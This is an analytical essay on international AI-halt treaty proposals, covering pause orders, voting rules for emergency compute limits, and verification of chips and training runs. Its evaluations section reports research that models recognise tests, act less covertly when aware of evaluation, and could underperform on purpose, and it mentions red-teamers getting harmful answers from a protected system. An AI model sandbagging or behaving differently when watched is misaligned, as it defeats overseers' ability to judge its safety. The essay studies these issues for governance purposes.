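The proposal's scope has also changed. In the original article, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, countries would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to escaping human control, which sounds like a general halt triggered by the state of the technology. The later paper proposes pausing the development of a particular model. If an American model failed its evaluations while a Chinese company was a month behind with a similar one, the general halt would stop both, but under the later paper the Chinese company could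 continue until the institutes reached a finding about its own model.

Neither version explains how a pause would end. A reader of the article complained that it left the crucial details to the institutes, and one of its authors replied that others still had a lot to fill in, including when to pause.

### The other proposals

In the framework convention by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the closest thing to a pause order is a change in a model's risk tier. If experts moved a model into the banned fourth tier during training, its government would have to stop the work. Politicians would decide how much risk to tolerate, and scientists would judge how much a given system posed. Even if better safeguards later reduced the risk to the third tier, only the joint international laboratory could develop the model, so the company might never resume work on it.

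Miotti's compute cap treaty has no international pause order. Article II requires states to prohibit "highly dangerous" AI regardless of its size, which could oblige a government to stop a training run below the cap. The treaty sets no standard of evidence for such a decision. A state that suspected another of building such a system would report it to the UN Security Council. Leaders would also have a hotline for AI emergencies.

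PauseAI wants oversight during training, but its proposal doesn't explicitly give the agency power to stop a run it has approved. Scholefield and colleagues don't mention a pause order in their account of Bilge's treaty either.

*A Narrow Path* would let national regulators shut down a training run or a whole project. In an emergency, a developer or its cloud provider could also be called on to shut down a model. A commenter on the plan objected that the company might hesitate because a shutdown would cost it money, and suggested letting the regulator shut down the model itself and letting companies sue for damages if it did so needlessly. This seems better, because the regulator would not lose revenue by acting quickly. ControlAI, the group behind the plan, has since proposed turning safety institutes into regulators that license developers, which would give the institutes legal power over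 companies, but only in their own countries.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the most relevant proposal of 2026, also includes no power to pause a single training run. It discusses how states might eventually relax a general limit, which raises many of the same problems as letting a paused run resume.

### Who has to prove what

An order to pause can be based either on proof that the model is dangerous or on a lack of proof that it is safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it probably will be in most cases.

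The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses two different burdens of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. In their next sentence, states must act if the institutes "determine" that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an evaluation suggests that a model is hiding an ability but cannot confirm it, the institutes have neither been convinced that the risk is acceptable nor determined that it is unacceptable. Training would continue, because only a determination triggers the pause.

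The original article was stricter. Developers of more capable general AI would have to show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, "say, 0.002% per year", or one in 50,000. The article describes this as the level of risk we accept for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal of less than one in 10,000 per year for reactor core damage, which is five times looser. The comparison is also weak because a damaged reactor does not threaten all of humanity.

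No developer could show by trial that the annual risk is below one in 50,000. Being 95% confident of that would take about 150,000 years of accident-free operation, though the years run by parallel copies would count towards the total if their failures are independent. The evidence would have to come from understanding how the model works. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes might require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks stay below a set level. By March 2025 the UK's institute had published one provisional sketch of a safety case, covering a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

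Miotti and Wasil argued in another 2023 paper that developers should carry the burden of proof, as they do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, developers would prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. They conceded that nobody can do this yet and suggested broader risk assessments in the meantime. Requiring this proof today would amount to a ban on everything above the threshold. PauseAI would allow training beyond the level of GPT-4 only if developers could guarantee safety, even if that meant never allowing it.

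Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, supports the opposite rule, under which a regulator must prove danger. He wants tests so convincing that a bad result would persuade policymakers to pause development, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Such a trial would be more persuasive than a biology quiz but would take much longer, and the training run would continue in the meantime.

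### What evaluations can show

Evaluations are the main evidence under either rule. Scholefield and colleagues describe them as an immature science. Small changes to a prompt's wording can significantly alter the results, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

Righetti thinks a reassuring test result is more informative than a worrying one, because a model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, while one that can answer them may still be harmless. This holds only if the model performs as well as it can, since a model that deliberately did badly would get the same result as one that lacked the ability.

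Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. This awareness also affects behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated.

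These findings cast more doubt on good evaluation results than on bad ones, so evaluations are better grounds for ordering a pause than for ending one. A model that behaves well may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. Deceiving testers is a reason to worry even when the model may suspect a test, although some models might treat an artificial scenario as a game.

Tests of resistance to misuse have a similar weakness. Finke describes an exercise in which testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system. None got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people got all ten within five days.

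How much the quality of evaluations matters depends on the rest of the treaty. The MIRI drafts could tolerate poor evaluations, because their cap on the size of training runs is supposed to keep models well short of superintelligence even if inspectors miss something. A mistaken pause would also do fairly little harm, since permitted runs are small. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no cap to fall back on if the institutes wrongly clear a model.

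### Letting work resume

A developer whose run is paused has a strong incentive to satisfy the inspectors, even if the underlying problem remains. Finke raises this concern about general limits, saying that companies would put substantial effort into meeting the conditions for relaxing them, regardless of their purpose. A developer could keep adjusting a model until it passed the test that had triggered the pause. Inspectors would need tests the developer had not seen, and would probably want an explanation of what had gone wrong.

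Some supporters of MIRI's approach doubt that a treaty can specify much more in advance. In a discussion under *New report*, a post announcing the November draft, one participant rejected the complaint that the draft lacked an exit plan. The participant argued that the governing body could judge safety cases once developers had produced credible ones, and that anything more specific would be artificial. Finke also thinks states should work out the conditions later. A new organisation would propose them during the agreement's first five years, but the states would have to accept them, because an organisation acting alone might be too lax or too strict.

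That procedure would be far too slow for a single training run. A treaty could still combine the two ideas by having the technical body lift individual pauses under published criteria that states had approved. The criteria would need frequent revision because, as Finke points out, nobody has yet specified ability levels in a way that developers cannot game.

Companies could also agree to pause without a treaty. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop some of its work, and other developers should be told and do the same. They would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary or rest on a contract, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. If it were voluntary, a company could leave as soon as stopping became expensive. Any agreement among competitors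 to stop work might also break antitrust law. But the scheme would make a rival who is a month behind pause too, because one failed evaluation pauses everyone. Under the MIRI drafts, pausing everyone would require an order against a whole class of runs.

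## Emergency changes to the limits and the votes behind them

A pause order stops particular training runs. If someone discovers a way to train powerful models with much less computing power, pausing runs will not be enough, because the limits themselves will be too high. Both MIRI drafts therefore let one official change the limits immediately. Whether the change lasts longer than a month depends on a council of 15 states in one draft and on two governments in the other.

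### The Director-General's thirty days

If inaction poses a security risk, Article III of the September 2025 draft lets the Director-General immediately change the limits on training computation, the size of chip cluster that states must monitor, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Scher and colleagues kept this power almost word for word in the November draft.

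Suppose that on 1 March a researcher publishes a method that achieves any given ability with a tenth of the computation. On 2 March the Director-General could lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and the threshold for oversight from 10²² to 10²¹. Sixteen H100 chips, which take about a week to reach the old threshold, would reach the new one in less than a day, so the Director-General would probably also want to reduce the size of cluster that can stay unmonitored. Keeping the time at a week would mean reducing it from sixteen chips to fewer than two. If the council had not approved any of these changes by the start of April, all the old limits would return, even though the method would still be public.

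The new cluster size would achieve little in the 30 days before it lapsed. Both drafts give states 120 days from the start of the agreement to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. If states had as long to comply with an emergency change, it would lapse 90 days before their deadline. It might be better to start with a smaller cluster size. In an August 2025 talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher set the limit at eight H100s.

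An emergency ban on research could work faster, but it would be harder to reconcile with national law. Both drafts require states to punish banned research, so an international official could turn a legal experiment into an offence from one day to the next, and each government would need a law that allowed this. If the council then failed to approve the ban, the researcher could publish on day 31, and a later ban could not withdraw the paper from circulation.

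The drafts place few conditions on the power. They do not define a security risk or stop the Director-General from announcing the same change again on day 31, so a limit could stay in force indefinitely without a vote. The power also covers increases, so the Director-General could raise the ceiling for a month if a government argued that it urgently needed a larger model to defend against cyberattacks. Under the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, a thousand H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and the resulting model would still exist after the old ceiling returned. The drafters presumably intended to allow only reductions, and they could state this in the text.

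### Fifteen states or two

The September draft's Executive Council has 15 members with one vote each. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The treaty's parties elect the other ten from across regions for two-year terms. Ten members make a quorum. If the council doesn't reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those "present and voting" decides.

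If all 15 members vote, eight votes are enough to keep an emergency limit. If only ten attend and none abstains, six are enough. The draft doesn't define "present and voting", but abstentions normally don't count as votes, so if four of those ten abstained, four votes would be enough to keep a limit that binds every party. The permanent members have no veto here, so the United States could vote against a lower ceiling and still have to obey it.

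Opponents of an emergency limit might do better to boycott the council's meeting than to vote against the limit. If all 15 members attended, six votes against would lose to nine in favour. If those six stayed away, the nine remaining members would be one short of a quorum, so the council could not approve the limit and it would lapse. The five permanent members would need only one elected member to join them in such a boycott. The drafters could prevent this by keeping an emergency limit in force until the council has a quorum to consider it.

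In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and any "proactive" decision requires consensus. An emergency limit can last beyond thirty days only if both governments approve it, so it ends if either one refuses or fails to answer.

Suppose each government has a 70% chance of approving an emergency limit and decides independently. A two-member council that needs both votes would keep the limit 49% of the time, while a full council of 15 that needs eight votes would keep it about 95% of the time. Allies would often vote together, so the real gap would probably be smaller. The November draft allows the council to grow, but under consensus each new member makes approval less likely, and with five members the chance of keeping the limit would fall to 17%.

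| | September 2025 MIRI draft | November 2025 MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states | United States and China |
| Votes to keep an emergency change after 30 days | Eight of 15, or six of ten | Both |
| Fewest states that can end it | Six by staying away, or five voting against at a meeting of ten | One |
| Ordinary change to a limit | Council majority | Technical body, probably unless a member vetoes |
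| Amendment of the text | Every party | Both council members |

The November draft's smaller council would be better informed, because the technical body must pass everything it receives or produces to the American and Chinese governments. The September draft's *Article XIII* lets the agency test models to find out whether the limits need revising, but governments might receive only a summary of the results, so ten elected members could be voting on a danger they could not check.

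### How a veto affects tightening and loosening

Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax its limits. It does protect the standing limits. If the United States wanted to raise the ceiling to 10²⁵ FLOP because its companies were complaining, China could refuse, and the ceiling would stay at 10²⁴. Under the September draft, a majority could raise it even if both countries objected.

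An emergency reduction works the opposite way. If the two governments disagree, the higher limit returns, so the less worried government has the final say. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), an essay about the politics of the November draft, describes a plausible future in which this would matter. One government is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. They might agree on a treaty but disagree about whether a particular discovery justifies a limit ten times lower.

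Requiring consensus might also make governments reluctant to approve an emergency limit that they thought sensible. The lower limit would have no end date, and either China or the United States could block a return to the old one. China might accept a limit of 10²³ FLOP for a year but not for as long as the United States wanted. The council could avoid this problem by approving the limit for a fixed period.

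A better rule would let an emergency reduction continue until both governments voted to end it, and would require both to agree to any increase. This would give the Director-General a great deal of power, since one sympathetic government could keep any reduction in force. Governments might accept that if the text also limited how far the Director-General could lower the ceiling. Neither draft distinguishes between reductions and increases in this way.

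The emergency power also depends on someone holding the office of Director-General. The September draft requires two-thirds of the council to approve an appointment, and the November draft requires both governments to approve it. Neither draft names a deputy, so under the November draft one government could leave the post empty, and nobody would have clear authority to make an emergency change. Directors-General serve four years and may serve a second term if the council reappoints them, so under the November draft a Director-General who wanted a second term would need to stay on good terms with both the US and Chinese governments.

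### Whether a member can veto sooner

The November draft does not make clear whether the United States or China could cancel an emergency change during the first thirty days. Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, which seem to include decisions by its head. But it also provides that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", and it mentions the veto only for what happens afterwards. The thirty-day period would guarantee nothing if either government could cancel the change on the first day.

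Lawyers usually let a specific rule override a general one, which would protect the change for the full thirty days. The drafters' commentary supports the other reading. It praises the technical body's ability to decide quickly but adds that its decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". Guaranteeing the thirty days still seems the better reading of the article itself, but a government that wanted to ignore an emergency limit would have a respectable argument.

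The case for a veto over pause orders is stronger, because the technical body issues them and they look like decisions. One argument against it is that an earlier line in Article III mentions a veto over the body's "recommendations", and an order is not a recommendation. Another is that Article IV expressly makes exemptions, but not pause orders, subject to the council's veto. Both arguments are probably too weak to overcome the general rule and the commentary.

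If a veto can cancel a pause order but not an emergency change, the Director-General would sometimes have a reason to choose the broader measure. For example, if a model at an American company alarmed the inspectors and the United States was likely to veto a pause, the Director-General could instead lower the ceiling below the size of that model's run. This would stop the run for a month, along with every other run of that size. Shielding both measures from a veto for the same thirty days could avoid this problem.

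The September draft has a similar gap. Its council must accept or reject an emergency change after seeking consensus for at most 24 hours, but the text doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. It is unclear whether a change voted down on the second day would end immediately or continue until day thirty.

### Ordinary changes and exemptions

The September draft has conflicting voting rules for exemptions. Article IV requires two-thirds of the council to approve one, but Article III requires two-thirds only for appointing or recalling the Director-General and adds that "all other decisions require a majority". On a full council, a majority is eight votes and two-thirds is ten. If a company's exemption got nine votes, its government would cite Article III and opponents would cite Article IV. The two-thirds rule should probably prevail because it deals specifically with exemptions. Adding a phrase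 such as "unless this Treaty provides otherwise" to Article III would resolve the conflict.

Exempting one activity would be harder than raising the limit for everyone. Article XIV of the September draft lets the Technical Secretariat change definitions and methods with a majority vote of the council, and this seems to include the FLOP limits. Nine council members who wanted to let a medical company conduct a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could not exempt it, but they could raise the limit to that level for every developer in the world if the Secretariat proposed the change.

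*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that details such as the numerical limits would plausibly not appear in the treaty itself. If negotiators moved the limits into an annex, the Conference of the Parties would revise them on the council's recommendation. Every member state would have a vote, but the conference might meet only once a year unless someone called a special session.

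In the November draft, an ordinary change may be easier to keep in force than an emergency one. Article III has the technical body "propose" changes to technical definitions, which suggests that the council must adopt them, but Article XIV lets the body make the changes itself, subject to a veto. MIRI's later summary matches Article XIV, with the body updating the limits as needed. If that reading is right, an ordinary reduction would stand even when both governments did nothing, while an emergency reduction would lapse. The Director-General could guard against the lapse by issuing both on the same day.

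This would also make the limits easier to loosen. The technical body could raise the ceiling, and the increase would stand unless the United States or China objected. Both would presumably be watching, but requiring their written approval for any increase would be safer.

### Why the council shrank

Scher and colleagues wanted to centralise only what they had to, such as setting and clarifying the limits. The United States and China would verify compliance through their own intelligence services, which would leave them more autonomy than relying on an agency. The earlier plan in Scher's talk relied on a central agency modelled on the IAEA, although he noted that American and Soviet nuclear treaties had worked without a third body. The drafters expect other major powers to join only if it suits their interests, so they leave the rest of the council's membership to negotiation.

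MIRI compares the arrangement to a wartime coalition. Its examples include the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Such partners don't need to trust each other or share a view of the future, as long as each thinks the common threat is worse than the other partner. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is not the usual kind of external enemy and that the threat might not be clear enough to unite anybody.

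Another argument for the smaller council is that a vote cannot force a superpower to comply. If 14 states voted to keep a limit and the United States refused to enforce it, the limit would fail in the country with many of the most capable developers. On this view, the November draft only formalizes a veto that both countries would have anyway.

A written veto is much easier to use than breaking or leaving a treaty. Under the September draft, a government that lost a vote would have to break the treaty openly or give a year's notice of withdrawal to escape a limit, and other states could respond. Under the November draft, it could decline to approve the limit without violating anything or giving a reason. Some governments that would veto a limit would not break a treaty to avoid it.

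Under the November draft, an amendment takes effect when the United States and China agree to it. They must send the proposal to the other parties with an explanation, but they don't need anyone else's consent. They could even amend the agreement so that only council members may train above the ceiling. The obvious objection is that this rule lacks legitimacy. Early international organisations decided by unanimity because people thought that states should not be bound against their will, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. Only the United States and China keep that protection under the draft.

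Other states may recommend amendments, which the council can ignore, and the council may invite some of them to join its debates without a vote. Countries whose factories the agreement depends on would find this hard to accept. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, yet the Netherlands would have no say in the limits. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the drafters suggest that it could declare itself bound without being a party, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then be unable to help write the rules for its own factories, although China could.

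MIRI argues that the agreement can work even if some countries stay out, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing can detect and deter outsiders. But the United States and China do not control all of these by themselves, so the argument makes it more important to keep the Netherlands and Taiwan satisfied. A seat on the council would be one way to do that.

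A larger council also has drawbacks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a joint project to build human-level AI rather than a halt, but the trade-off is similar. Its preferred design would be less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council than a project led by the United Nations, but also less legitimate. The September draft tries to avoid the stalemate by giving the permanent members seats without vetoes. Those five governments would have to agree to this before the treaty could take anything like its intended form, and expecting them to do so may be the least realistic part of the draft.

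Forethought lists several ways organisations give some members more influence, including weighted votes, permanent seats and separate majorities in different groups of states. One compromise would be to keep an emergency limit if most council members and at least one of the two AI superpowers approved. Neither superpower could then end the limit alone, but the other members could not keep it if both objected.

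### Rules in the other proposals

Miotti's compute cap treaty relies on a yearly conference to review the ceiling but does not specify a quorum, a majority or any other voting rule. It also does not specify whether a state that disagreed with a new ceiling would have to follow it. Treaties usually change only with the agreement of their parties, so one state could probably hold up a reduction or at least refuse to be bound by it.

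The lack of a rule for changing the ceiling may matter less at first than later. The treaty takes effect 60 days after a second state ratifies it, and two like-minded governments could agree on a new ceiling by telephone. With a hundred parties, it would become a serious problem. Article XI lets any state impose stricter limits at home, so a worried government could act alone the day after a discovery, but it could not make its rivals follow.

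If states managed to create the agency Miotti wants, it would take over adjusting the limits, but the treaty has no rules for how its members would vote.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave negotiators to choose the members and voting rule of the political council in their AI safety protocol. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, relies less on votes among governments because it bases the decision to pause on a network of safety institutes. The network would still need its own voting rule.

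### Lifting the limits for good

Both MIRI drafts have unlimited duration, and neither contains a test for deciding that the halt can end. In the September draft, abolishing the ban would need an amendment. Any party may propose one, but a third of the parties must support considering it and every party must then accept it, so one small state could keep the ban in place for all of them. If the Executive Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so any party can still block it.

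A council majority might achieve nearly the same result without an amendment, because only changes to an article's purpose or to the voting procedures need one. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. Six states at a meeting of ten could raise the ceiling to that level and so permit training on the scale of nearly every model that existed then. The draft does not specify how large an increase would count as a change of purpose.

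Under the November draft, the United States and China can jointly lift the restrictions at any time. Scher and colleagues suggest that they wait until there are strong controls on misuse and proliferation and an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. These conditions are not in the articles, so they would not be binding. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but it cannot change the agreement. The drafters acknowledge that three years may be too long. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, which is the drafters' figure, the computation needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold between conferences.

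Miotti's treaty would require its future agency to have "compelling evidence" of safety before lifting the ceiling. The agency would also do the research, so it would be judging its own work. Even if it lifted the ceiling, Article II would still require states to prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they took, and the treaty has no amendment procedure for repealing that ban.

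The 20-year moratorium in *A Narrow Path* would give governments and companies a date to plan for, but nobody knows whether 20 years would be too short or much longer than necessary. Finke's plan avoids guessing now by working out the conditions later, but states would have to sign without knowing how the limits would end.

Online commenters disputed whether the November draft has an exit plan at all. Its critics mostly favoured continuing AI development more slowly, with researchers building the most capable systems they can confidently control and using them to work on safety. One critic argued that the draft would hold back practical safety research by banning so much AI research, and said this could fairly be called the lack of a good exit plan. Another objection was that a long halt gives politics more time to go wrong. The same critic reported that wargames of such a regime had often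 ended in its collapse.

Supporters pointed to the council's power to judge safety cases later, and added that MIRI clearly wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually. One suggested that a government laboratory could ask the governing body for more computing power for safety experiments. If independent researchers confirmed that the experiments needed it, the body could commission a data centre. The November draft partly supports this, since the technical body may exempt safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe. But it doesn't provide for independent reviewers or a research data centre, and either government could veto the exemption.

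Supporters and critics of the November draft disagreed partly about what counts as an exit plan. The draft has a procedure for ending the halt, and supporters thought this was enough because future officials will know more than today's drafters. Critics wanted a plan for producing the knowledge that would justify ending it. The draft does much less to provide that. The long halt is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, but the draft's articles create no safety research programme, whereas the September draft lets states make voluntary contributions to one.

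Safety might not be the only consideration in a decision to resume AI development. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. If researchers solved alignment after 15 years, the United States and China would both have to agree to resume, and the government that expected to lose the next race would have a reason to find the evidence unconvincing. A state could not get around this by leaving the agreement, because the September draft's *Article XV* requires a departing state to help certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. Under the November draft, it must also give up or disable its large chip clusters.

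## Verification before and during a halt

Before a halt, inspectors need evidence that a training run is dangerous or illegal. During it, they have to confirm that the work has stopped and that nobody has moved it elsewhere. One saved copy of a model or one honest employee might provide enough evidence to justify a halt, but inspectors need far more to show that a whole country contains no hidden training run.

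*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that developers describe their work accurately, that the work follows the rules, that declared data centres are not also doing something else, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A pause order would rest mainly on tests of whether a model follows the rules. Inspectors would also need to confirm that they have the right model, since a developer could give them an older, weaker checkpoint. Confirming a halt depends more on ruling out hidden work and hidden data centres.

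A state that wanted to cheat would look for the method that inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors caught 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the state would build a hidden data centre.

### Registers and declared facilities

Verification in the November 2025 MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, starts with chips. The draft limits clusters outside declared facilities to sixteen H100s, which is two standard eight-chip servers, so a third server in the same building would exceed the limit. Owners of larger clusters keep ownership of their chips and may use them remotely. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every such cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

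States have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register must list the chips' location, type, number and any serial numbers, and how they are connected. States must update it at least every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the technical body must approve the move. Broken chips count as working until they are destroyed under supervision, so a state cannot exempt working chips by reporting them as broken.

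The register would be updated too rarely to catch a violation by itself. If a thousand H100s disappeared the day after an update, someone could use them to complete seven training runs at the ceiling, each taking about 12 days, before the next update was due. Inspectors at the site would have to notice that the chips were missing.

The 120-day deadline also conflicts with the drafters' plan for meeting it. Under an appendix to the draft, states would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. A government that followed this plan exactly would be in breach of Article V on day 121. The gap also matters for safety, because a hidden cluster of just under 100 H100s could reach the ceiling about six times in two years. Negotiators could set a later deadline for small clusters, although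 the drafters warn that a staged approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips.

New chips should be easier to track than existing ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher estimated that only about three factories make the main processors for AI chips, and inspectors could record everything that leaves them. He called the estimate speculative.

### Finding hidden chips

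A government can find most of the chips on its own territory by requiring owners to report them, checking sales records and sending the police where the reports and records don't match. It is harder to convince a rival that the search was honest. In the talk, Scher gave the example of China telling the United States that Chinese citizens had handed in their chips. The United States would want to check, which he conceded would be difficult.

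Very large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs as much electricity as a city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

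The table shows the cluster sizes for which the drafters rate each method very useful to foreign states checking a government's declarations.

| Method | Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 and above | Smaller sites, which look like ordinary buildings |
| Electricity monitoring | 10,000 and above | Clusters inside factories that already use a lot of power |
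| Inspections | 100 and above | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Sales and supply records | 16 and above | Smuggled chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | 16 and above | Projects with few and loyal staff |
| Location tracking by chip firmware | None (somewhat useful from 16 to 100) | Owners who don't install the update |

The most worrying clusters may be those with around 1,000 chips. Satellites could easily miss one, yet it could reach the ceiling in less than two weeks. Sales records should reveal such clusters if their owners bought the chips openly, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred clusters of that size.

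Data centres could also be hidden in buildings that use a lot of power for other reasons. The drafters suggest sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Most declared chips would keep running existing AI services, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Article VII of the November draft lets the technical body choose among several methods, none of which is reliable by itself.

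One way to verify compliance is to have operators declare their work and then rerun parts of it. To check a training run, inspectors would take two successive checkpoints, repeat the training steps between them on a computer they trust, and see whether the result matches the later checkpoint. They would need to rerun only a random sample of the work. If an operator had falsified 1% of the declared work, inspectors would detect it about 63% of the time by rerunning 100 pieces, and about 95% of the time by rerunning 300.

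Reruns can show that declared work happened, but they cannot detect work that the operator left out. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might design code or data to fool the test. Running the same model twice can give slightly different answers, so inspectors need a way to control this variation or tell it apart from cheating.

To catch undeclared work, inspectors could estimate from the chips' power use how much computing they have done, and compare that with the total the operator has declared. But in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips, so the comparison might miss illegal training on that many. Those 1,000 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in less than three hours.

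Limiting the connections between chips would avoid this problem. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas chips that answer users' questions exchange little data. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into small groups of chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. The chips could still serve users, but a large training run across many groups would be very inefficient.

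Scher's example was a group of 64 chips. At the speed the drafters assume, 64 H100s could reach the ceiling in about six months without contact with other groups, and 10²² FLOP in less than two days. Smaller groups would be safer, but the largest models might not fit on them. Scher also doubted whether the limits would work if developers got better at training over slow connections, and Barnett reported in 2026 that they were improving. The November draft bans further research on such methods, but developers would still know the existing ones.

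Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even harder to draw, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving users. Inspectors who relied on network traffic might notice only the occasional updates to the model's parameters.

Baker and colleagues discuss devices that would intercept data passing between chips and check it against what the operator declared. Some versions could be added to existing hardware, but the strongest would need new equipment around the chips, and researchers still have to work out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

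The chips could provide the most detailed evidence. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's activity. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors run a test on a model without seeing its parameters and let the developer confirm that only the result came out. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. However, Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break current versions, and a government that owned the chips would have plenty of time to try.

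Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal chip security would take two to five years to develop. The estimate assumes skilled government attackers who would face serious consequences if caught. Until then, the drafters want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips.

That access would be weakest at military and intelligence sites. Article VII lets the technical body accept fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities and rely more on automated methods. Governments would probably not sign without an exception like this, but the technical body would then rely more on the least mature methods at the sites where a government would be most likely to hide a training run.

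### Confirming a shutdown or a pause

It is easier to confirm that a data centre is off than to find out what a working one is doing. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts. Nobody would notice that in a data centre using 70 megawatts, but it would be obvious in one that was supposed to be using almost nothing. The November draft's requirement to power off chips that inspectors cannot verify is therefore more practical than it may sound.

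| Sign that chips are off | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Power meters show almost no use | A second power supply or a meter that someone has altered |
| Sensors detect no waste heat | Chips that have moved to another site |
| Network traffic has stopped | Training within the cluster, which needs little outside contact |
| Inspectors or cameras can see the chips | Working chips that someone has replaced with broken ones |

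Inspectors would want several of these signs at once. For example, they could check serial numbers against the register to confirm that all the chips were present, then leave power meters and tamper-proof cameras to show whether anyone switched the chips on.

A pause order is harder to check, because it stops one training run while the rest of the data centre continues to work. The operator could relabel the run as something else, and inspectors would again have to tell different kinds of work apart. They might find it simplest to have the operator switch off every chip the run had used, although the chips might then sit idle for months.

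The developer would also still have the partly trained model, saved as a checkpoint. Someone could copy the checkpoint onto a few drives and resume training elsewhere. Baker and colleagues base their approach on tracking chips partly because stored data takes up so little space. The November draft does not require the developer to lock away its copies. Such a rule would stop a careless developer from resuming the run but not one that had made a secret copy, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

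### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Whistleblowers can reveal violations that sensors miss. Article X of the November draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations, as well as their families. It overrides confidentiality agreements, allows anonymous reports, and requires states to offer asylum and safe travel. The drafters considered paying whistleblowers but worried that this would look like rewarding citizens for betraying their countries.

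Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods that are nearly ready to use. How well the programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each participant had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, compared with 18% for a project with 20. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff.

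The draft's whistleblower protections would probably be weakest against the two most powerful governments, the United States and China. Mistreating a whistleblower violates the agreement, but the Executive Council would have to establish the violation, so either government could probably block a finding against itself. The draft also provides for American and Chinese officials to interview AI researchers, but lets the researcher's home state supervise the interview. The supervision is meant to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but few people would reveal a secret government project in front of an official from that government.

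States would also use satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. Article X prohibits them from interfering with each other's lawful remote surveillance under international law, or deliberately concealing anything from it. The ban on concealment is useful because disguising a data centre as a warehouse would itself break the agreement, even before anyone knew what the chips inside were doing.

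### Who can order a challenge inspection

If intelligence points to an undeclared site, both MIRI drafts allow a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to the site. The drafts take this idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention and differ mainly in who can approve an inspection.

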